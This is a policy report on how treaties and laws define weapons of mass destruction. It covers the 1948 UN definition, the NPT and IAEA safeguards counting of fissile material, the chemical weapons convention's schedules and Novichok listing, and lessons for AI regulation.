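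## "Weapons of mass destruction": a broad label with a clause for future weapons

Unlike terrorism, "weapons of mass destruction" has had a UN definition since 1948, made up of a short list and a clause covering weapons not yet invented. A similar definition might suit AI, where the worrying systems may not exist yet. But the UN definition was written for a modest purpose, and a later Soviet attempt to ban future weapons of mass destruction ran into difficulty over what the ban would cover.

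### A definition to divide the work between two commissions

The phrase entered diplomacy on 15 November 1945, three months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for the elimination of atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". The UN General Assembly used the same words in January 1946 when it gave this task to a new Atomic Energy Commission, but neither the leaders nor the Assembly specified the other weapons.

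The omission became a practical problem in 1947, when the Security Council created a second body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, and told it to stay out of the first body's field. The new commission had to work out where its own field ended, so one of its American advisers, Franklin Lindsay, suggested a test based only on a weapon's effect. According to Time, his test would have covered any invention able to destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake.

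The commission preferred a more concrete definition. The United Nations' *Résolution adoptée par la Commission des armements de type classique* (1948), dated 12 August, claimed jurisdiction for the commission over all armaments and armed forces except atomic weapons and weapons of mass destruction. It said that weapons of mass destruction should include atomic explosives, weapons made from radioactive material, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. A further clause, as summarised in the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), adds any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other listed weapons.

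The list is easy to apply. The word "lethal" excludes tear gas, and "radioactive material" covers a device that scatters radioactive dust without a nuclear explosion. The clause for future weapons is harder to apply because the listed weapons differ so much in their effects. An atomic bomb can destroy a city, whereas a chemical shell may kill a few soldiers, and the commission did not say how closely a new weapon had to match either. Officials also cannot make the comparison until they have some idea of the new weapon's effects.

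These weaknesses did not matter much in 1948, since the worst result of a mistake was that the wrong commission would discuss a weapon. The Soviet Union nevertheless voted against the resolution because it wanted the UN to handle atomic and conventional disarmament together, and the definition was meant to divide that work. The UN replaced both commissions with a single body in 1952, but diplomats kept using the definition.

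### Treaties that use the phrase without defining it

The Outer Space Treaty's ban covers nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" and applies in orbit, on celestial bodies and elsewhere in space. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 similarly bans such weapons from the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Neither treaty defines "weapons of mass destruction", although an interpreter could use the 1948 resolution as evidence of what diplomats usually meant by the phrase.

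This vagueness has caused little trouble, probably because both treaties name nuclear weapons separately. Governments were most worried about those, and the ban covers them whatever else the phrase includes. A heavy metal rod dropped from orbit is a borderline case. It would contain no explosive or poison but might do great damage, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it qualifies. No government has deployed one, so the question has not had to be settled.

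Both treaties also restrict where states may put weapons but do not stop anyone from developing them, so a laboratory never needs to determine whether its research involves "weapons of mass destruction". States regulated the weapons themselves through other agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons and separate conventions for biological and chemical weapons.

### The Soviet proposal to ban weapons that did not exist

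In September 1975 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty against new weapons of mass destruction. In a letter reproduced in the United Nations' *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (1975), he warned that science could now produce weapons "even more dangerous than nuclear weapons". Under the attached draft, states would promise not to develop or manufacture new types of weapons of mass destruction or "new systems" of them. In place of examples, the draft had a bracketed note: "to be specified through negotiations on the subject".

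The draft treaty was less sweeping than it sounded. It would not automatically ban an unforeseen kind of weapon that emerged after it took effect; the parties would only have to negotiate about adding it. It provided for no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating would first consult it and could then complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The draft also protected research for peaceful purposes.

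On 11 December the UN General Assembly (1975) adopted a resolution with the Soviet draft annexed. The Assembly asked the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to work out a treaty with expert help. The committee first met on the subject in April 1976, and the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 2926 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1976) describes these first meetings in detail.

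The leading Soviet expert, an academician named Fokin, said that a list of the weapons then imaginable might omit more threatening ones that emerged later. He accepted that the treaty needed some definition and suggested basing it on a weapon's targets, its method of operation and the losses it caused. The American delegate, Joseph Martin, asked which items the treaty would name as examples, which weapons the Soviet experts expected to see, and what physical principles might produce them. He also asked how the parties would agree that a "new area" of weaponry had emerged.

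Fokin's examples included infrasound, mind-altering chemicals, radiological weapons and "ethnic" weapons that would exploit biochemical differences between populations. An East German toxicologist added dioxin, which he said could make a town permanently uninhabitable. The Soviet delegate, Roshchin, sorted possible weapons into those that would use known principles, those that still lacked the necessary technology, and those that would depend on principles "about which we currently know nothing". He answered Martin's last question by saying the parties would negotiate.

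Western governments had several objections. Canada wanted the treaty to be specific enough that every party would know what it had promised. West Germany saw verification as an apparently insurmountable problem. West Germany and Britain also suggested that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered genetic engineering, one of the supposed new dangers. A new treaty on genetic weapons would have wasted effort, and it might also have implied that the Convention did not apply to them. Roshchin protested that every member of the committee had a duty to help give the proposal content. The American mission reported a general feeling that the proposal "still lacked essential definition and substance".

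American, British and other Western experts joined a second round in August. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1976) shows that the Soviet position had become more precise by then. The ban would apply to weapons of mass destruction that worked on different physical, chemical or biological principles from those existing when the treaty took effect. It would not cover improved versions of existing weapons. This at least gave the parties a fixed baseline, which the Bletchley description of frontier AI lacks, but governments could not have used it to determine which research to stop.

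Britain supported the aim but called the task an "apparently limitless problem". Its delegation argued that the possible weapons either belonged to the atomic, biological and chemical categories already under negotiation, or depended on science that needed many more years of work. It said the UN could review new developments as they arose. In January 1977 a British minister told Parliament that his government doubted whether "a single all-embracing convention" would lead to effective agreement, according to Hansard (1977).

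Poland and Bulgaria replied that the purpose was to prevent such weapons from ever being designed. The Soviet delegation added that states find it harder to give up weapons they already have. This is a good argument for acting early, but the same committee was also negotiating a largely preventive treaty on environmental warfare, which opened for signature in May 1977. States could describe what that treaty prohibited, the hostile manipulation of natural processes, even though nobody could yet do much of it. States can apparently ban a technology before it works, as long as they can say what it would do.

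The delegates also disagreed about whether the 1948 definition had already solved the problem. Sweden said that nobody had seriously challenged the definition and that it already covered future weapons of comparable destructiveness. Bulgaria considered it an illustrative list, unsuitable for a legal instrument. Sweden was right that such weapons would count as weapons of mass destruction, but this did not make them illegal, because no treaty prohibited weapons of mass destruction as such.

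The Soviet Union revised its draft in 1977 and added an annex of examples, including infrasonic and electromagnetic means of harming living things. That December, the General Assembly reaffirmed the 1948 definition and urged states not to develop weapons of mass destruction based on new scientific principles. It also asked the Geneva committee to consider agreements on specific weapons as experts identified them, the approach Western states preferred.

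That approach did not produce a treaty either. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, a category everyone could describe. The talks stalled, partly because some states wanted the treaty to cover attacks on nuclear power plants too. The Acronym Institute records that an ad hoc committee worked on the subject from 1979 to 1992.

The broader proposal survives as a recurring UN resolution, which Belarus has sponsored since 1996. The United States broke the consensus on it in 2005 and cast the only vote against it in 2008, arguing that no new weapon of mass destruction had appeared since 1948 and that states should concentrate on existing problems. The point about priorities is reasonable, but the same argument could have been used in 1938 against preparing for nuclear weapons. In January 2026, Belarus again supported a universal treaty that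 would ban new types before anyone produced them (Belskaya, 2026, *Statement by Permanent Representative of Belarus L.Belskaya at Plenary Meeting*). That November, 177 countries backed the resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to SB News' *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*, but there is still no treaty after half a century.

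### More than fifty official definitions

Seth Carus, of the US National Defense University, found more than 50 official definitions of "weapons of mass destruction" used by governments and international bodies, and sorted them into six groups. The simplest covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A second adds radiological weapons, and a third also adds high explosives. A fourth covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons only if they can cause mass destruction or mass casualties, while a fifth covers any weapon that can. The broadest group also includes means of mass disruption, such as cyberattacks.

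A truck bomb is a weapon of mass destruction under the third group of definitions but not the first, and a small quantity of poison qualifies under the first but may not under the fourth. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) uses an earlier version of the survey, with over 40 definitions, to argue for abandoning the phrase. Enemark calls the uncertainty about its meaning "profound", but concedes that officials and academics use it everywhere.

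Carus interprets his own count differently. He argues that the 1948 definition is authoritative because the General Assembly has reaffirmed it and diplomats have relied on it for decades in arms control. Most of the rival definitions come from domestic agencies and legislatures with other purposes. He is persuasive about diplomacy, where even the 1976 argument started from the 1948 text. But that text does not bind national legislatures, and Enemark's complaint is much stronger against domestic law.

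### How the phrase has drifted in American law

*When Is a Drug a Weapon?* (Del Terzo and Dunne, 2025) counts at least four definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" in US statutes. The main criminal law defines the term by type of weapon, including bombs, grenades, and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and sets no minimum scale of harm. Prosecutors used it against Timothy McVeigh for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, but also against people with pipe bombs.

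Two other statutes, one on defence against these weapons and one on foreign intelligence surveillance, define the phrase by effect. Both require an intention or capability to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people", a number Congress never specified. A law on stopping illicit shipments simply refers to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and their precursors. Another, which lets the armed forces assist in emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction, does not define the term. A pipe bomb can therefore be a weapon of mass destruction in a criminal trial but not under the shipping law.

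On 15 December 2025 President Trump extended the phrase further, designating illicit fentanyl and its "core precursor chemicals" as weapons of mass destruction in Executive Order 14367 (Federal Register, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, 2025). The order describes the drug as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and notes that two milligrams can kill. It covers only fentanyl made, distributed or held for distribution in breach of drug laws, so it excludes fentanyl used lawfully as a medicine in hospitals.

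Fentanyl does not fit the criminal statute well. A chemical weapon under that law must be "designed or intended to cause death or serious bodily injury", and traffickers generally want their customers to live. Synthetic opioids killed about 73,000 Americans in 2023, but those deaths followed millions of separate sales. The government has a better case under the definitions based on capability. Del Terzo and Dunne calculate that a kilogram of fentanyl contains about 500,000 lethal doses. They also note that Russian forces used an aerosolised fentanyl derivative to end a siege in a Moscow theatre in 2002, and more than 110 hostages died.

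The president cannot amend a statute by executive order, so the courts would have to decide whether trafficking meets any of these definitions. The label is attractive to the government because of the powers it brings. If judges accept that trafficking is a weapons offence, prosecutors could permanently confiscate assets under a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The order also directs officials to consider military support under the emergencies law, whose central term Congress left undefined.

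The order's wording on precursors, "such as Piperidone", works like a residual clause. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* (2025) suggests that the vagueness may be meant to stop traffickers from escaping the rule by altering their formulas. But it also leaves legitimate businesses and foreign governments unable to tell when Washington might accuse them of enabling terrorism. Brookings also warns that if other countries start to designate potent drugs as WMD, controls on nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons could weaken. That warning is speculative, but terrorist plots with such weapons are very rare and fentanyl dealing is ubiquitous, so an agency that gave both the same priority would have little time left for the plots.

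## Nuclear weapons: counting material instead of defining the weapon

The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, does not define them in any of its eleven articles (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Article II forbids most parties to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or "other nuclear explosive devices", but it does not specify when manufacture begins. If a country bound by Article II enriches uranium, casts it as metal, shapes it into a sphere and surrounds it with explosives, it has plainly broken the treaty by the end, but the treaty does not identify the step at which it did so.

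The treaty is much more exact about who must make this promise. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The date leaves almost nothing to interpret. It also means that no country can gain nuclear-weapon status by building a bomb later, and this permanent inequality is one reason India has never joined.

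The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) gives the five nuclear-weapon states a joint vocabulary in English, Chinese, French and Russian, but it is not part of the treaty.

Latin American governments did define the weapon in the 1967 *Treaty of Tlatelolco*. Article 5 covers any device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics suited to warlike use. The first condition is a matter of physics, but the second is open to argument. The treaty also permitted nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, and Argentina and Brazil took this to mean they could develop their own devices. The United States and others answered that any peaceful nuclear explosive would also work as a bomb.

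The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids arguments over whether a peaceful nuclear explosive is a weapon by barring non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. In return, Article V promised them any benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost and under international observation.

### How inspectors count

The treaty leaves verification to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and record-keeping, on all "source or special fissionable material" in their peaceful nuclear activities. The agency's statute defines those terms by listing substances, chiefly uranium, thorium and plutonium. A country cannot make a nuclear explosion without enough plutonium or enriched uranium, so inspectors can check for missing material without having to define a weapon.

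The state declares its nuclear facilities and material, then records everything that enters or leaves each site. Inspectors check the records, weigh containers and analyse samples. Seals and cameras help them confirm that nobody has moved the material between visits.

To decide how much effort this requires, the agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives the current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, the value is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a country would have to enrich it further before using it in a bomb. The values allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

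The agency also has to detect a diversion before the material becomes a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the reasoning that detection should take about as long as a country would need to convert the material into weapon components, assuming it has already built the plants it needs, tested its methods and assembled the non-nuclear parts. For highly enriched uranium, the agency's target is one month. It allows more time for some countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

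Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships out 55. It should have 105 kilograms left, but inspectors measure 104.2. The missing 0.8 kilograms, which accountants call "material unaccounted for", is a tenth of a significant quantity. If the typical measurement error in this balance is half a kilogram, the gap is unremarkable. A gap of 8 kilograms would be sixteen times the typical error, and inspectors would need an explanation for it.

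The same method is much weaker at a large plant. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Somebody could remove enough for a bomb without producing a suspicious balance. In 2003, for example, Japan acknowledged a shortfall of 206 kilograms that had accumulated over 25 years at its Tokai reprocessing plant, which extracted plutonium from spent fuel. It later attributed much of this to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the fuel had contained. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and more frequent balances.

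### Are the quantities too large?

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, less than the agency's figure, and designers have since learned to use less. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the agency's values were about eight times too high. If they are right, a country could divert enough material for a weapon and stay below the amount inspectors aim to detect.

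Moore explains why the figures have nevertheless stayed the same since at least 1980. Inspectors must visit often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between inspections, so halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many visits. The agency is chronically short of money, and any change becomes a political dispute among its members. Moore defends the figures only as inputs to an inspection plan, and says people misread them when they treat them as the minimum needed for a bomb. This answers the charge that the agency got the physics wrong, but not the complaint that its plan may miss a bomb's worth of plutonium. Moore accepts that there is arguably a "hole" in the system.

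The line at 20% enrichment is also partly a convention. A significant quantity is 125 kilograms of uranium at exactly 20% but about 380 kilograms at 19.75%, although the two materials are almost identical. Some companies now want reactor fuel just below the line, and Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists has warned that this fuel could be useful in weapons.

### India's explosion and the trigger lists

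India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, and India had promised both countries that it would use their help for peaceful purposes. India said it had kept the promise, but Canada had warned that it would not regard any nuclear explosion as peaceful, and it ended nuclear cooperation. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

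India had not violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it had never joined. It had abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, according to the list in the IAEA's bulletin. The supply contracts were weak because they relied on the word "peaceful" and did not expressly exclude explosions.

Article III of the treaty also caused difficulty for exporters because it does not name the equipment it covers. It lets them supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing or producing fissile material to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the material comes under safeguards. A country that interpreted the phrase narrowly could win export orders at the expense of one that interpreted it broadly, so suppliers began meeting in 1971 under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list. They published it a few months after the Indian test. The list, which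 includes reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment equipment, became known as a "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards.

The test also led seven suppliers to found what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group included France, then outside the treaty, and published its own guidelines and list in 1978. These lists share a weakness with the terrorism treaties, because governments tend to extend them after something has gone wrong. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought machine tools and other industrial goods that were useful for building a bomb but were not on the lists. The group added a separate list of such dual-use goods in 1992.

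The Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists have no treaty force, so governments can also make exceptions to them. In 2008 the group exempted India from its requirement that buyers put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the IAEA still inspects only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the agency inspects only selected facilities.

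### What counts as manufacture

In July 1968 William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a Senate committee how the American negotiators understood "manufacture". Building a prototype explosive device would count, as would producing components that could be useful only in one. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would not count in itself, provided the material was under safeguards. Evidence that an activity was intended to produce a bomb would tend to show a violation. Foster doubted that any general definition could deal with every case.

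His answer combines examples with a test of purpose. It is useful evidence of what one of the main drafters meant, but the other parties never adopted it as an agreed interpretation. It also allows a country to come very close to building a bomb while insisting that its purpose is peaceful.

Iran is the hardest test of this approach. It says it enriches uranium for peaceful purposes, and Article IV of the treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive until 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills. Under Foster's test, the enrichment would be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose.

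By June 2025 Iran had accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty had produced uranium enriched to that level. At 60%, the stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Jerusalem Post puts one significant quantity at about 42 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) says there is "no credible civilian justification" for so large a stockpile. That is a strong inference about Iran's purpose, but the amount of material alone cannot prove it.

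The IAEA's board did not have to settle the question to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025. It based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities, and also found that the agency could not verify that nobody had diverted material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined later that month, and the inspectors left. They had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says that they no longer know the stockpile's size, composition or location.

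The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In September, the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China, which opposed the move, could veto any action (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). It was the first such referral in twenty years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

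Iran's ambassador objected that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram", and that continuing attacks made inspections impossible. *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) sets out the legal argument. He is right that nobody has proved diversion. But safeguards require the state to account for its material, so inspectors do not have to prove that it is making a bomb, and the June 2025 finding concerned failures before the war. His objection about the attacks is stronger, since the agency withdrew its own staff for safety reasons. It does not fully explain why Iran has also withheld a written account of the stockpile, though Iran may fear that its enemies would use one to choose targets.

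In November 2026 the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors, and the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the first attacks, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports. Iran told the agency it would not discuss a return to monitoring while President Trump was threatening further strikes, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The definition of a significant quantity is as clear as it was before the war, but inspectors cannot apply it at sites they cannot enter.

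### The dispute over "zero yield"

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. During the negotiations, the nuclear powers considered allowing very small ones. The United States favoured a limit equivalent to about 2 kilograms of TNT until 1995, when President Clinton proposed a complete ban, which became known as the zero-yield standard. The United States interprets this standard as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Experiments that compress plutonium without starting one remain legal, even though they may release a tiny amount of nuclear energy.

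This is a precise physical criterion, but the treaty's text does not contain it, and American critics of the treaty have long doubted that Russia follows it. Detection is a bigger problem. A global network of sensors can pick up explosions well below the size of a normal weapons test, but it cannot reliably detect one equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT. A government could also set off a larger device inside an underground cavity to muffle the shock.

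Late in 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of testing nuclear weapons, and both denied it (Lederer (2026), *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts (The Straits Times (2026), *US says it conducted experiment*). The experiment imitated the muffled tests that China is alleged to conduct in secret, according to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. The test ban treaty would let inspectors visit a suspected site, but only once it enters into force, and several nuclear powers have not ratified it. Agreeing on a definition of "explosion" would therefore not settle the accusations.

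### Why fissile material is a good thing to count

Fissile material suits this kind of control because it is scarce and physical. A country needs reactors and reprocessing plants, or large numbers of centrifuges, to produce it in quantity, and nobody can copy plutonium like a computer file. Inspectors can weigh it and identify it by its radiation. Nuclear weapons also require it, and no substitute is easier to get.

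Better designs have reduced the amount of nuclear material a bomb needs, but physics prevents them from reducing it to almost nothing. A figure from 1980 can therefore still be useful, whereas computer export limits from the 1990s were obsolete within a few years. Laws that set compute thresholds and proposals to monitor AI chips are attempts to find a similar quantity in a field that changes much faster. Even so, the statutory list of nuclear materials has needed supplementing. Neptunium, a reactor by-product, can also fuel a bomb but is not on the list, and in 1999 the IAEA's board arranged for voluntary monitoring of it.

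A state can hold nuclear material without building a weapon, however. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, over 5,000 significant quantities, and most governments accept that it has no bomb programme. They rely on Japan's openness to inspection and on political judgements that measurement cannot replace.

Counting also fails when a country hides the material or the plant that makes it. Iraq accepted regular inspections of its declared material throughout the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same sites. After the Gulf War exposed this, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places where a state has declared no nuclear material. States can choose whether to accept it. Iran applied it provisionally but stopped in February 2021, more than four years before the first strikes.

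## Chemical and biological weapons: a test of purpose supported by lists

Poisons and germs are harder to control by counting than plutonium, because they are common and have many ordinary uses. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, the gas that German forces released at Ypres in 1915, and vaccine researchers grow anthrax bacteria. A treaty that banned the materials themselves would shut down much of industry and medicine. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore prohibit any biological agent or toxic chemical unless its type and quantity fit a permitted purpose. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose AI.

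### Applying the test to a chemical

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II of the convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". This is wider than the 1948 UN definition of weapons of mass destruction, which mentioned only lethal chemical weapons. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

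The permitted purposes are peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. Because the drafters listed what is allowed, they did not have to foresee every way of misusing a chemical.

Phosgene, for example, is a choking gas that killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and manufacturers now use large amounts of it to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic. The treaty covers it because it is toxic. If a plastics company makes 20,000 tonnes a year and pipes all of it to the next stage of production, the phosgene is not a chemical weapon, because the purpose is industrial and the quantity matches the plastic the company sells. If the company then fills cylinders with five tonnes for an army that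 plans to release it over enemy trenches, those five tonnes are a chemical weapon, even though the substance is identical. Shells specifically designed to spread the gas are also chemical weapons, even when empty, because the definition applies to chemicals and munitions "together or separately".

The conditions on type and quantity help when a government's stated purpose is doubtful. An army may keep a few grams of phosgene to test gas masks, but the same explanation would be implausible for forty tonnes. The test is much weaker for small quantities, since a flask of nerve agent in a military laboratory could be for antidote research or an assassination.

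### What the schedules are for

The general purpose criterion determines what is illegal, but it does not identify which of the world's many chemical plants inspectors should visit. To guide that choice, an annex to the treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, ranked roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare, according to UK government inspection guidance (2016).

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks but which a chemist can turn into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene.

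Each schedule has its own thresholds for declarations and inspections. Under the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance, for example, a site must make a declaration if it will produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year. The plastics company would therefore declare its phosgene, and inspectors could check that the declaration was accurate and that the plant's activities were consistent with the treaty. Many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must also declare themselves, because their equipment is versatile enough to make more dangerous chemicals.

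A company that made only 20 tonnes of phosgene would not have to declare it, but putting that phosgene into shells would still be illegal. The treaty's schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures" and do not limit the prohibition. Chlorine is not in any of the schedules, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had used it in Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Syria denied this.

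An AI agreement could likewise use a compute threshold only to determine which developers must report, and use a broader rule to define what developers may not do.

Many entries describe a family of molecules with a common structure. The entry for sarin also covers closely related molecules that may not have been made yet, so a chemist cannot avoid it by slightly altering the molecule. Such an entry works like a residual clause but is much more precise than "comparable in destructive effect" because chemists can check a structure against a formula. By the end of 2023, governments had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the treaty.

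The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* allows a chemical to be added to Schedule 1 if a state has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. A chemical can also qualify if it poses a high risk, for example because its structure and likely properties resemble those of a listed agent, so governments can list it before it is used in an attack.

They can also change the schedules without renegotiating the treaty. A government sends its proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who evaluates it, and the 41-member Executive Council then makes a recommendation. If the council recommends approval and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the conference of all the parties decides at its next session, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies governments.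 An ordinary amendment is harder to pass, because a single negative vote can defeat it, and governments must ratify it if it is adopted.

### Novichok

Soviet chemists began developing the nerve agents now known as Novichoks in the 1970s. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme to the press in 1992, a few months before the chemical treaty opened for signature, but negotiators left the agents out of its schedules. He published their structures in a book in 2008. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers still said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. Governments that knew more had a reason to stay silent, since listing the agents publicly would have shown other countries what to make.

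In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, nearly 40,000 tonnes. On 4 March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, as did a police officer who was poisoned after going to their house. That June a local man found a perfume bottle containing the agent and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who died in July. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied any involvement.

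The general purpose criterion had covered Novichoks since the treaty took effect in 1997, because they are toxic chemicals and murder is not a permitted purpose. Russia did not argue that the attack was lawful because the agent was unlisted. The treaty would also have required Russia to declare any large Novichok factory, because it counts as production facilities plants that make unscheduled chemicals that can be used as weapons and have no permitted use above one tonne a year.

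The gap in the schedules mattered more for small amounts. A laboratory that made a few hundred grams of a Schedule 1 agent for protective research would generally have to declare the work and accept inspections. The same laboratory could make a Novichok without routine declarations or inspections, and the strict limits on transferring Schedule 1 chemicals between countries did not apply. Listing the agents earlier would have made such work harder to explain if discovered. It probably would not have prevented the Salisbury attack, because a government willing to hide a weapon could have left a listed agent out of its declaration.

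The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1 in October 2018. The Executive Council recommended approval in January 2019, but Russia objected. The council had turned down Russia's own list of additions. The two sides compromised after Russia dropped one group of chemicals from its list, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. They added the two families, one further Novichok and a separate class of nerve agents called carbamates. These were the first changes to the schedules in the treaty's history, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack on the Skripals.

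Only ten weeks later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found that the nerve agent in his blood and urine resembled the newly listed Novichoks in structure. It was not in the amended schedules, but the general purpose criterion still covered it.

### Tear gas and sedatives

The hardest cases for the criterion involve law enforcement. The treaty defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical whose irritant or disabling effects appear rapidly and "disappear within a short time" after exposure ends. Police may use such agents, but Article I forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare, so the legality of a tear gas canister depends on how it is used. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas, but did not say who had used it.

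The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" but doesn't define law enforcement. The word "including" suggests the police may use them for something besides riot control, and governments disagree about what. Some accept only riot control agents, apart from special cases such as executions by lethal injection. On a wider reading, the police could use a stronger drug to end a siege as long as its type and quantity were consistent with that purpose.

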